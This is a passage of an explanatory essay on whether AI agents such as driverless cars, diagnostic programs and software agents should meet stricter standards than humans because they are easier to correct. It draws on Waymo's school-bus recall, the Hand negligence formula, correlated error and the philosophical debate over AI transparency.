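# Should AI agents be held to stricter standards than humans because they are easier to correct?

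## What is being compared: correctability, standards and the human baseline

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as driving a car, diagnosing a patient or running software, rather than only answering questions. As agents take on work that people used to do, regulators, hospitals, companies and courts have to decide how well the agents must do it. Some argue that agents should meet a higher standard than people, because engineers can fix a fault once and send the fix to every copy of an agent, whereas each person has to learn separately.

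Under Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, a driver who passes a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing faces a fine of $500 to $1,250 for a first offence. When driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did the same in 2025, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars in under two weeks, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The update may not have worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating because most of the incidents came after it. Still, the question is whether Waymo's cars should be held to a stricter standard than human drivers because one update reaches all of them, while a fine reaches only one driver.

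"Asking more" needs pinning down first, because people use the phrase for at least three different demands.

### Three meanings of "a stricter standard"

The *release bar* is the level of performance a system must show before anyone may use it. The *conduct standard* is the test for judging a single act or error once the system is in use. The *duty to correct* is the obligation to find, fix or withdraw faulty behaviour after release.

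| | Driving | Diagnosis | Software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release bar | A regulator admits a driverless car only after its maker shows that it crashes less often than human drivers. | A hospital adopts a program that reads chest scans only once it misses fewer tumours than the hospital's radiologists. | A company lets an agent change live code only after its trial changes have caused fewer failures than the engineers' own. |
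| Conduct standard | After a crash, a court asks whether a prudent driver would have slowed sooner. | A review panel asks whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour that the program missed. | After an agent deletes a customer's database, the company asks whether a careful engineer would have checked for a backup. |
| Duty to correct | The maker must cure its cars of rolling through stop signs, or take them off the road. | The vendor must find out why the program misreads images from one brand of scanner, and repair or withdraw it. | The developer must stop the agent from repeating the deletion, or cut off its access. |

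Human drivers already face a release bar and a conduct standard. The state licenses them as competent and then holds them accountable for their actions, as the UK government observed in a policy paper on self-driving vehicles. The duty to correct has a much weaker human counterpart. A driver who gets a ticket has to pay it, but nobody checks a month later whether that driver's habits have changed, let alone whether other drivers share them. For machines, a strict duty to correct may therefore be a new kind of rule rather than a harsher version of one that people live under.

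A system can meet one of the three demands and fail another. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Judged on total deaths, these vehicles would easily pass a release bar set at human performance, but most people would still call the driving unacceptable. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, treat lower total harm as necessary but not sufficient, and they count negligent driving as a separate failure. In a slide deck from the same year, Koopman (2024) also listed recalls and the repair of specific hazards as a separate item among the things "safe" might mean.

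So a person can accept one demand and reject another. Someone who worries mainly about deaths on today's roads may want machines in use as soon as they match people, judged by the same test of care but with a far stricter duty to fix what goes wrong. Someone else may prefer strict testing before release and some leniency afterwards. The essay *Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, leans partly that way. It calls for firm requirements in plainly risky places such as school zones, and for regulators to commit in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself prove fault. A person who suspects that updates cause new faults could support a high standard for release but object to a duty to patch every fault quickly.

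A conduct standard can also be stricter in what it requires a party to show. After a crash, investigators can demand a driverless car's record of what it perceived, but no such record exists for a bus driver. Changing Lanes argues that inspection after an incident is fair, but a standing requirement to justify every decision in advance is not.

### The four parts of correctability

Correctability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably people can find a fault, remove it and keep it from returning. For a system that runs in many copies, spreading the fix is a fourth part. A system can do well on some of these parts and badly on others.

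*Finding the fault* means noticing that something went wrong and then working out why. Faults are often easier to notice when a machine does the work. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, points out that a driverless car has cameras that run all the time and its brand painted on the side, whereas many drivers who hit an animal speed away. This advantage varies with the work, though. A wrong diagnosis may come to light only when the patient returns months later, and a record of what the program did will not reveal it sooner. With learned systems, working out the cause is often harder than noticing the fault.

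*Removing the fault* means changing the system so that it acts correctly in all the conditions that trigger the fault. A fix that works for the bus in the video but fails for a bus on a hill at dusk removes very little of the fault.

Machines and people differ most in *spreading the fix*. A fine may work well on the person who receives it. Police in Austin, Texas, send a $300 citation to drivers whom a school-bus camera catches, and according to an article in School Transportation News, only 1 percent of ticketed drivers re-offend (presumably counting just those whom a camera catches again). But drivers who haven't received a citation learn nothing from it. An update to a machine can reach the whole *fleet*, meaning all copies of a system that run the same software. How far it spreads depends on who controls the copies. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all, while a hospital that runs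 its own copy of a diagnostic program may stay on an old version for a long time. Koopman and Widen note that using the same computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet improve together but also gives every vehicle the same weaknesses. A fault that all copies share is a *correlated error*, and it recurs wherever the same conditions arise.

*Keeping the fault from returning* is easy to forget, because a fix looks finished once it is released. A later update can undo it, or conditions can change so that the old mistake reappears in a new setting. People relapse too, but at different times, whereas an update can bring a fault back in every copy of an agent at once.

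A fault is corrected for good only if all four parts succeed. Suppose that finding the fault, removing it and keeping it out each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another, and that copying never fails. The fault is then gone for good in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or about 73 percent. Since copying is already perfect, only improving the other three parts can raise that figure.

### What retraining involves

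People write the rules in ordinary software. One line might tell a self-driving car to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights. If that line is wrong, an engineer can find it, rewrite it, and usually trace which other parts of the program depend on it. Such fixes can break other things too, but the engineer can at least read what changed.

A learned model has no such line. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input (camera images, a scan, a written request) into an output (a steering command, a diagnosis, the next step of a task). Training sets those numbers. Engineers feed in an example, and a computer compares the model's output with the output they wanted and calculates an error score, the *loss*. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight *w*, one step looks like this:

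new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step over many examples until the outputs are good enough.

Retraining resumes this process with new material. To get a driving model to wait for school buses, engineers would collect or simulate encounters with buses and mark the right behaviour in each. They would mix these with many older examples, so that the model keeps what it already did well, and run the training again. The new version would then need *validation*, testing to show that it is good enough to release. This has to include situations that have nothing to do with buses, because the same weights serve many behaviours. A change that makes the car wait longer for a bus might also make it hesitate behind delivery vans, and nobody can predict that by inspecting the weights.

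A reader's comment under Masley's essay distinguishes systems that are "built" from systems that are "grown". With a built system, an engineer could point to the line of code behind a decision, and people could be confident that the fix was robust. This distinction is a problem for Masley's case for the accountability of computers, which rests on how easily people can reprogram them, because access to a grown system's weights does not tell anyone which ones to change.

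Real products usually mix learned models with hand-written code. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo described its remedy as new software that stops the car from putting another vehicle's progress ahead of waiting for the bus, but did not specify whether engineers had retrained a model or edited a rule. Companies that run software agents can also rewrite an agent's instructions or remove a permission without changing the weights. For a comparison with human learning, the mechanism matters less than the result, so "retraining" can reasonably include software updates to a learned system as well as further training.

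### Which humans?

Any claim that a machine does better or worse than people needs a *human baseline*, the human performance used for comparison. The baseline could be the performance of an average person in the job, a careful and competent one, or an expert, and the choice can reverse the result.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and drivers looking at their phones. Crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, 30 percent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026). NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports 3,208 deaths, or 8 percent, in crashes with a distracted driver. The distracted-driving figure comes from police reports, which differ from state to state. An estimate for 2019, based on observing drivers directly, was far higher, at 10,546 deaths.

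Suppose that human drivers are involved in 100 deaths over some distance. Excluding crashes that involve a drunk driver leaves roughly 70 deaths, over a distance that is probably only slightly shorter. A driverless system with 80 deaths over the full distance would do a fifth better than the average human driver but still worse than sober drivers. This estimate is crude, since some of the excluded crashes would have happened anyway, but it shows how far apart the two baselines are. The UK's Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), likewise treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than average.

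Human behavior also falls short of what the law requires. Drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to survey-based figures in Education Week (2026). A self-driving car that must never pass a stopped school bus is therefore held to the same legal rule as human drivers, but to a much higher standard than human drivers as a group meet. People who say that machines should be held to "a stricter standard than humans" do not always make clear whether they mean stricter than the law or stricter than what people actually do.

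The choice of baseline also matters when judging a single event. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Changing Lanes sets out competing verdicts on the car's driving. The car did well compared with an average driver, because it braked faster than most people could have. Waymo also uses a tougher comparison, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. But a careful driver, or a professional such as a bus driver, would have slowed down before any child appeared, because of the double-parked cars and the crossing guard. If the car did not slow down beforehand, it drove badly by that standard.

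Even once the type of driver is settled, a fair comparison is difficult. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi on city streets in good weather is a poor match for the average motorist, who drives a twelve-year-old car, sometimes in snow. Automatic emergency braking might also account for all of a safety gain, even if the computer driver performs worse than a person would in the same car. Correcting the software makes the comparison harder still, because each update produces a slightly different driver with a shorter record of its own. After several updates, it is unclear which version the accumulated miles apply to.

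Other fields also have several possible baselines. A program that reads scans might be compared with a specialist, with a tired generalist on a night shift or, where no doctor is available, with no reading at all. A software agent might be compared with one engineer working alone or with an engineer whose colleague reviews every change, and the pair will let fewer mistakes through.

### Who has to meet the standard

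Fining a car does not deter it, so some person or organisation has to meet whatever standard applies to an AI agent and pay when it is not met. In Austin, citations from the school-bus cameras go to the vehicle's registered owner, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* confirms that the driverless taxis are registered to Waymo LLC. The company received the tickets and also had to fix the problem.

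Masley thinks little is lost when the machine itself isn't punished, because punishment is only a means to better behaviour and people can monitor and reprogram a computer directly. That seems right about the machine, but it leaves out the company, which needs a reason to spend its engineers' time on the fault. A $300 ticket that hurts a commuter is trivial to a large firm. Bad publicity or the threat of a recall probably gives it a stronger incentive.

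Responsibility can fall on the developer who builds the system, the operator who runs it, or the user. Waymo is both developer and operator, which makes responsibility simpler to assign. In *Self-driving vehicles*, the UK Department for Transport set out plans to name an organisation responsible for each self-driving vehicle, require a licensed operator where there is no driver, and impose sanctions if standards slip. Recommendations for the UK law, reprinted by the government, also left users some responsibility. They included an offence for engaging the system when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state, and a defence for someone who has just taken back control, if they drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a competent and careful driver in that situation.

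In a hospital, the developer may control the model, the hospital chooses to use it, and a doctor signs the report. With a software agent, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent around it, and a customer supplied the passwords. These parties differ in their power to fix problems. Usually only the developer can retrain the model. An operator can restrict the system or switch it off, and a user can often do little more than report the fault and stop using the product.

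## The argument that cheap correction justifies a higher bar

Developers can change an AI agent far more directly than anyone can change a driver or a doctor, so it seems natural to expect more of the agent. People who think so rarely write out their reasoning. In full, it would go something like this:

1. When an AI agent has a fault, its developer can fix it once and copy the fix to the whole fleet.
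2. When people have the same fault, someone has to retrain them one at a time.
3. So it costs less to prevent a given amount of harm by correcting AI agents than by correcting people.
4. Whoever can avoid a harm more cheaply owes more care to avoid it.
5. So the companies behind AI agents owe more care than people who do the same work.
6. So AI agents should meet a higher bar than people.

The argument works only if being able to avoid a mistake more easily means owing more care to avoid it, a premise people usually leave unstated. Ease alone does not create a duty. A car is cheaper to repaint than a house, but nobody concludes that cars ought to be better painted. Still, the premise is plausible. If a child is drowning, a bystander holding a lifebuoy has less excuse for doing nothing than one who would have to swim out.

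The last step, from more care to a higher bar, is weaker than the earlier ones. "A higher bar" could mean the release bar, the conduct standard or the duty to correct, and a company might owe more care for one of these but not the others.

### What each version of the argument claims

The best evidence on how much effort correction takes comes from *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), in which an economist compares two studies he helped write. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively black names. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. In the second, he and three colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that picks out the sickest patients for extra help. Its designers had measured sickness by health care spending. Because society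 spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated how ill black patients were. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who receive extra help.

The hiring bias took months to find. The researchers collected advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. To test the algorithm, they only had to feed in patient records and look at the output, which they could do hundreds of thousands of times. The algorithm's bias was also easier to fix. The résumé results showed bias on average but didn't identify any one firm, and training people about implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The researchers built a prototype of the algorithm without the bias, the manufacturer did the same, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help building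 a replacement.

Yet Mullainathan calls for regulation and doesn't conclude that algorithms should be allowed less bias than hiring managers. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would employ trained auditors to examine it. He points out that financial firms already have to keep similar records. His proposal would amount to a duty to find and fix faults, without setting a particular standard that algorithms must meet before release.

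His example is also a favourable one, because the fault came from a single choice about what to measure, which is much easier to locate than a problem spread across millions of weights. The fix was a prototype, still some way short of a repaired system in daily use, and Mullainathan mentions the pitfalls of fixing algorithms. The algorithm had also affected roughly a hundred million people, so even a fault that is easy to find can do a lot of harm if nobody looks for it.

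*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is much stricter than the rules for people. Laws against falsehood often require an intention to deceive, actual harm, or both, and people are not prosecuted for white lies.

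They give two reasons for the difference. The first is that the usual sanctions work poorly on machines. Laws about intention are hard to apply to a program, and a program need not care about its reputation. People who pay others to lie for them also risk an accomplice talking, but someone who uses a program to lie needs no accomplices.

The other reason is that high standards should cost less for AI systems than for people, at least eventually. Evans and colleagues support this with four considerations:

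- AI systems may come to meet standards that even scientists and lawyers, after long training, sometimes fail to meet. There would then be fewer violations to punish.
- Developers might build systems that cannot lie even when their owners tell them to.
- Checking is cheaper. Certifiers can test a system before release, and companies can record everything it writes for later review, which would mean constant surveillance if anyone did it to a person.
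- A ban on lying could cost people some of their free speech and privacy. AI systems have less of a claim to either.

*Truthful AI* argues from how easily AI systems can comply with a standard, which is a broader idea than how easily they can be corrected. None of its four points is that retraining is easy. Easy checking comes close, but it makes faults easier to find, not easier to remove. Systems that cannot lie would benefit from easy copying, but their developers would have built them correctly from the start rather than corrected them later. Someone could accept all four points and still believe that AI systems are very hard to correct once people are using them.

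Masley's essay is closer to the popular version of the argument. It responds to an old slogan, apparently from an IBM presentation, that a computer can never be held accountable. Masley asks readers to imagine performing neurosurgery on everyone who behaves badly. He argues that this would work far better than shaming or fining them, but would be "deeply evil and totalitarian". People do the equivalent to computers all the time without anyone minding. So correcting a machine raises few moral objections, in addition to being financially cheap.

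Masley thinks computers already face much higher standards than people and wants to keep it that way. As evidence that the standards are higher, Masley points out that a Waymo car's killing of a cat in San Francisco drew wide attention, although human drivers probably run over between 75 and 150 times as many animals across the distance Waymo has driven. Masley hardly argues for keeping the standards higher. The essay is mainly about whether people *can* hold computers accountable, which doesn't settle how good a computer has to be before anyone uses it.

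### The cost of a precaution

American law has a well-known formula for the idea that people owe more care when harm is easier to prevent. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the owner shared the blame for leaving the barge unattended.

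Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

The court thought it fair to require someone aboard the barge during daylight working hours, because barges were constantly moving in and out of the wartime harbour.

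The formula makes the unstated premise more exact. Suppose a company and a group of human drivers cause the same expected loss, *PL*, through the same fault. Both owe the correction if it costs each side less than *PL*, and neither owes it if it costs each side more. Being cheaper to correct therefore changes what a side owes only when *PL* falls between the two costs.

The burden of precaution, *B*, includes more than money. Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, so a person's freedom belongs in *B*. Surveillance and neurosurgery would belong there too if imposed on a person, though people are content to impose the equivalents on machines. These burdens mostly disappear for an AI agent, so *B* may be lower for a machine even when the engineering is expensive.

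Suppose a fault in how people drive causes 500 accidents, each costing $20,000, among 100,000 drivers every year. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars has a fault that does the same damage. Retraining costs $200 per driver, while one software fix for the whole fleet costs $2 million. Assume for now that both remedies work perfectly, and count only one year of accidents.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
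|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (*PL*) | 500 × $20,000 = $10 million | 500 × $20,000 = $10 million |
| Cost of correction (*B*) | 100,000 × $200 = $20 million | $2 million |
| Cost per accident prevented | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Is *B* less than *PL*? | No | Yes |

The company is obliged to make the fix, but the retraining isn't required of anyone. Even a single driver has no duty to retrain, because that would mean spending $200 to avoid an expected loss of $100.

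These figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them can change the conclusion. If drivers remembered their training for more than two years, it would prevent over $20 million in losses and become worthwhile. Targeting the training would help even more. If 10,000 of the drivers caused half the accidents and someone could identify them, retraining only those drivers would cost $2 million, the same as the software fix, and prevent $5 million in losses. Austin's school-bus camera program does something similar by sending citations only to drivers caught on camera.

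The size of the fleet matters as well. In the example, the fault costs $100 per car per year, so a $2 million fix pays for itself within a year only if the fleet has more than 20,000 cars. When Waymo recalled its cars over school buses in 2025, it had 3,067. At the same rate of accidents a fleet of that size would lose about $307,000 a year, and the fix would take six and a half years to pay off. Copying software costs almost nothing, but somebody still has to pay for the first copy, so cheap correction is largely an advantage of big fleets. (A small operator might have cheaper options, such as keeping its cars away from certain streets.)

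An unreliable fix is also worth less. With the 73 percent chance of lasting success from the earlier example, its expected benefit would fall from $10 million to $7.3 million. The company would still be obliged to make the fix unless the chance fell below one in five or the fix caused enough new accidents to cancel the gain.

Hand was tentative about the algebra, and he wrote in the same passage that there could be no general rule about absent attendants. Comparing totals also ignores who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen made this point by imagining vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children near school buses. Still, the formula is hard to improve on as a statement of why ease of correction might matter at all.

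### Why the formula does not set a release bar

In the example, the company and the drivers face the same rule. The company has to do something the drivers don't only because the rule's requirements depend on costs, and their costs differ. This result doesn't require a harsher law for machines.

The company owes one particular precaution. The formula doesn't establish a release bar, which is a requirement for overall performance. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 accidents a year of all kinds, and the driverless fleet that would replace them would have 900, including 500 caused by the fault. The company owes the $2 million fix, which would reduce the fleet's total to 400. Keeping the cars off the road until the fix is ready would be a separate precaution, and each month of waiting would mean about eight more accidents than releasing the fleet with the fault still in it.

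Now suppose instead that the fleet would have 1,200 accidents a year, with 500 again coming from the fault. Waiting would then prevent about 17 accidents a month. The fix still costs $2 million and works equally well. The answer changes because the fleet's overall record is now worse than the human one. Easy correction might even be a reason to release the fleet earlier, since the company can repair the faults it finds.

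The formula does support one condition on release. A developer who knows about a fault and can fix it in a week should fix it before release, because a week's delay usually does very little harm. This condition is much weaker than requiring a driverless car to be twice or ten times as safe as a person.

The argument applies differently to the standard of conduct. When a driverless car passes a stopped school bus for the first time, the fact that an engineer could later rewrite the software doesn't make the driving worse, because the car couldn't use that fix on the street. But if it happens again months after the company learned of the problem, the company has probably skipped an easy precaution. Correctability makes repeated errors more serious than first errors, and the blame for them falls more on the company's conduct over those months than on the car's driving.

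The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a similar duty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, where they discuss AI systems that produce defamatory statements. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output and "continually update systems in response to new problems and threats". They would be held to a standard of reasonable care in all of this, so the cost of an update could matter.

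### Other grounds for a stricter standard

People who want to hold machines to a higher standard often have several reasons at once, and it's easy to think their case depends on correctability when it rests on another reason. One way to separate the reasons is to imagine an agent that nobody can change after release, perhaps because its software sits on a chip inside a sealed device. Any reason for strictness that still applies to that agent doesn't depend on agents being easy to correct.

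*Correlated error* easily passes this test. If 100,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 200 chance of an accident each year, they will have about 500 accidents a year, and in nearly every year the total will be between 430 and 570. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 driverless cars usually drives perfectly but has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a shared fault that makes every car crash. The fleet will also average 500 accidents a year in the long run, but most years will have none and an occasional year will have 100,000, which would overwhelm hospitals and probably end the use of driverless cars.

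Someone who dislikes that gamble has a good reason to demand more testing before release, or a gradual rollout, even if the fleet's average is as good as the human one. That reason is strongest for the sealed device. If the company could notice the fault and stop it after 1 percent of the cars had crashed, the bad year would have 1,000 accidents instead of 100,000, and the long-run average would fall from 500 a year to 5. So correctability weakens the argument from correlated error for a high release bar. Correctability and correlated error tend to occur together, because the shared software that spreads a fix also spreads a fault, and this may be why people treat them as support for the same conclusion.

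The first reason in *Truthful AI*, missing deterrents, also applies to the sealed device, because fines deter it no more than they deter an updatable one. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) answer in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people need penalties because their motives sometimes lead them astray. A machine without such motives doesn't need a penalty to keep it honest, so the lack of one is no reason to hold it to a higher standard. This answer works for the machine but not for the company that owns it, which may well have a motive to ignore a costly fault. A fine on the company would address that motive more directly than a higher bar for the machine.

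Ayres and Balkin rely on a further ground, liberty. American law is sometimes lenient towards people to protect their freedom. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, because a rule tougher on speakers would deter people from saying valuable things. An AI program has no political liberty and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin would judge it, and the people behind it, by an objective standard such as reasonable care. They also hold that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

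The liberty argument produces a stricter rule for machines than for people only where people get the leniency. Human drivers already have to drive as a reasonable person would, whatever they intended, so for driving the argument holds machines and people to the same standard.

### The dispute over transparency

Philosophers have argued more about opacity than about any other reason for holding AI to stricter standards. That debate is also about whether people may demand something of a machine that they don't demand of a person, so some of its arguments might apply to correctability.

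Zerilli and colleagues argue that if an explanation is good enough from a person, the same kind of explanation should be good enough from a machine. Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but these reasons are often rationalisations made up afterwards, and nobody can inspect the process in the brain that led to the decision. People accept this, and are satisfied if a judge mentions the factors that mattered and roughly how much each one counted. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms can offer about the same kind of explanation, for example by listing which facts about a driver raised an insurance quote and which changes would have lowered it.

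In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delay. Zerilli and colleagues reply that such a rule could keep better decision-makers out of the fields that have most to gain from them. In The Psychologist, researchers raise a similar concern about demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people, whom "we delude ourselves to understand".

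Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that the same opacity is as acceptable in AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly, in similar environments. Their hidden workings are fairly stable and alike, and people have had a long time to learn what to expect from one another. AI systems change fast, and their developers train them on different data for different goals. A biased manager will probably show familiar forms of racism, whereas an algorithm might produce new forms and conceal them in new ways. Hill also cites the more extreme fear that an AI system will destroy humanity in carrying out its instructions, which no human decision-maker's hidden workings would lead to.

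Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people, and adds that this is not a double standard because the same test applies to everyone: how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. If a new kind of human changed as quickly as AI does and might care as little about other people, Hill would ask for more transparency from them too. This has the same structure as the Hand formula, where one rule places different demands on parties in different situations.

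Other philosophers openly defend a double standard, and part of their case is close to the correctability argument. They argue that anyone who makes important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, and that more transparency is feasible for algorithms because engineers can examine an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can examine a brain. Engineers can also change the design. Because people don't have this control over one another's brains, these philosophers hold that people are more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other humans decide, and should by default hold algorithms to higher standards.

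The crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, shows why the design matters. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after one faulty sensor gave it a wrong reading, and 189 people died. Engineers needed to know that the design depended so heavily on a single sensor, because that was what they had to change. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high would be true but would not help them much.

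How much of this carries over to correctability?

The argument for transparency where it is feasible at a reasonable cost applies well here. It is close to what the Hand formula already implies, that somebody should take cheap and useful measures. Like the formula, it only supports requiring particular measures, not an overall level of performance.

The argument from control applies less well to learned systems than it first seems. Engineers choose a system's data and training method, but they can't set its behaviour as they would set a rule. The same philosophers who appeal to control also argue that some neural networks are so opaque that nobody can make sense of their reasons. If so, it is hard to see how people could control these networks enough to be fully responsible for each thing they do. The people who chose to deploy them would still be responsible for that choice, and that responsibility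 may be a better basis for strict standards than ease of correction.

Frequent updates make a system less stable, so a record built up under one version may not apply to the next. On Hill's test, a system that its developer changes every two weeks would need closer scrutiny than one that stays the same for years. Correctability would then be a reason for stricter checking because change brings uncertainty, not because correction is easy. Hill writes only about transparency and doesn't draw this conclusion.

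Zerilli and colleagues think people overrate how transparent humans are, and their suspicion of flattering comparisons seems useful here too. People could just as easily underrate how correctable humans are by comparing an ideal software update with an ordinary training course. In Austin, few drivers ticketed for passing a school bus are caught doing it again, while some of Waymo's cars did it even after their update. This suggests checking case by case whether machines are easier to correct, though it doesn't prove that people are.

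They also compare compulsory software upgrades to the continuing education that doctors, lawyers and tax agents have to complete. On that view, a duty to keep an AI agent up to date, including by retraining it, is equivalent to a rule that professionals already follow. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a doctor who attends a course on a new drug doesn't have to prove afterwards that they no longer make any of their earlier mistakes.

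Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception. They think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little reason to use it otherwise. This exception depends on how well AI can perform rather than on how easy it is to correct, so an excellent system would qualify even if it were almost impossible to correct, while a mediocre system that was easy to correct would not.

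Muralidharan and Savulescu doubt that transparency should be so central. For goals such as procedural fairness and the chance to contest a decision, they think it matters more whether someone can justify the decision than whether anyone can look inside the algorithm. A similar doubt applies to correctability. It is valuable because corrections prevent harm, so a system that rarely goes wrong needs it less.

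### Whether equal acts deserve equal judgement

A simple objection to this argument is that a machine shouldn't be judged more harshly than a person for the same act and the same injury. For example, a person and a driverless car might each drift into a cycle lane, at the same speed and for the same length of time, and each break a cyclist's arm.

As far as anyone knows, the stricter standard isn't unfair to the machine. But the company might object if it has to pay where a person would not. The cyclist hit by the human driver might also object, because they have a weaker claim to compensation than someone whose arm was broken by the machine.

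Courts already look beyond the outward act. In the Supreme Court of Wyoming's *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), a pickup truck was sliding on an icy highway when a cement truck came up behind it at 35 to 40 miles an hour. The cement truck's driver, Kenneth Graves, tried to pass on the left and then on the right, lost control, and hit the pickup. Graves had more than ten years' experience and had taken the highway patrol's defensive driving course. The trial judge told the jury that the reasonable person of the law is not "exceptionally skillful", and the jury found no negligence.

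The Supreme Court of Wyoming sent the case back. It held that a driver's unusual skill is one of the circumstances a jury may consider, and cited the rule that people with superior knowledge or judgement must use it reasonably. The court also quoted an 1855 New York decision that comes very close to the unstated premise about easy avoidance. Under that decision, the care the law expects varies with a person's "command of means to avoid injuring others". Where serious injury is likely and the means of avoiding it are completely within someone's power, ordinary care requires "almost the utmost degree of human vigilance and foresight".

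The injured driver had also asked the court to hold professional truck drivers, as a class, to a higher standard than other motorists, but the court refused. All drivers owe due care under the circumstances, and skill is one of those circumstances. In *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino*, another case about a truck driver, a Wisconsin appeals court made the same distinction. It saw some danger that jurors would think an instruction about truck drivers set a separate and higher standard, which it wrote would misstate the law. The distinction may matter less in practice than on paper. *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, an article on how to defend against such claims, observes that the rule doesn't expressly create a heightened standard but "seems to have that effect".

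*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) treats the human standard as a minimum for AI, so the standard can be raised but not lowered. Rane recounts the 1837 English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, in which a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land, ignored repeated warnings about fire, and then put a chimney through it. The haystack burned and the fire destroyed the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court ordered him to pay. Rane argues that a company likewise can't excuse its AI model by pointing out that such models are known to behave erratically.

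By analogy, the law would support a higher standard for a particular machine that can do more, but not for machines as a class. A driverless car that can see in every direction at once ought to use that ability. If it hits a cyclist its cameras detected three seconds earlier, it isn't much of a defence that a human driver would have missed the cyclist.

Correctability is a different sort of advantage. Graves had his skill with him on the ice and could have used it there. A car can't draw on its correctability in the moment before a collision. The advantage belongs to the developer, who can use it in the weeks before and after. So the analogy with skilled drivers gives the developer a heavier duty to correct, while the two drivers who drifted into the cycle lane may still deserve the same verdict on their driving. If the car had already done the same thing a month earlier and the company knew,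 the two cases are no longer alike. (The public often reacts more angrily to a machine's error in any case, but that anger needn't have anything to do with how easy the error was to fix.)

Tying duties to ability could also discourage companies from making their cars easy to correct. If a company owes more because it can update its cars quickly and keeps detailed records of what they do, it could owe less by making cars that are hard to update and keep few records. A company worried about lawsuits might do this, whereas people have little reason to avoid becoming skilled drivers just to escape blame, because skill is useful to them every day.

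Courts and regulators could close this loophole by considering what a company could have built as well as what it did build. A way to update the cars is itself a precaution, and leaving it out may be negligent if it would cost little compared with the harm it would prevent. The proposal in *Truthful AI* already works somewhat like this, since its test is whether AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise a falsehood. A company with a worse system than its rivals would face the same test, and the test would become harder as the technology improved, whether or not people became more truthful.

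## What it takes to fix a fault in a deployed system

Waymo's school-bus update took twelve days to reach every affected car in November 2025, but the company had needed more than six weeks after the first incident it knew of to produce a version it was willing to install. A real fix takes a series of steps, any of which can go wrong, although the Hand formula example treated it as a single purchase. Copying the software, which is usually what people have in mind when they call machines easy to correct, comes near the end and is one of the easier steps.

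### From the first report to a working fix

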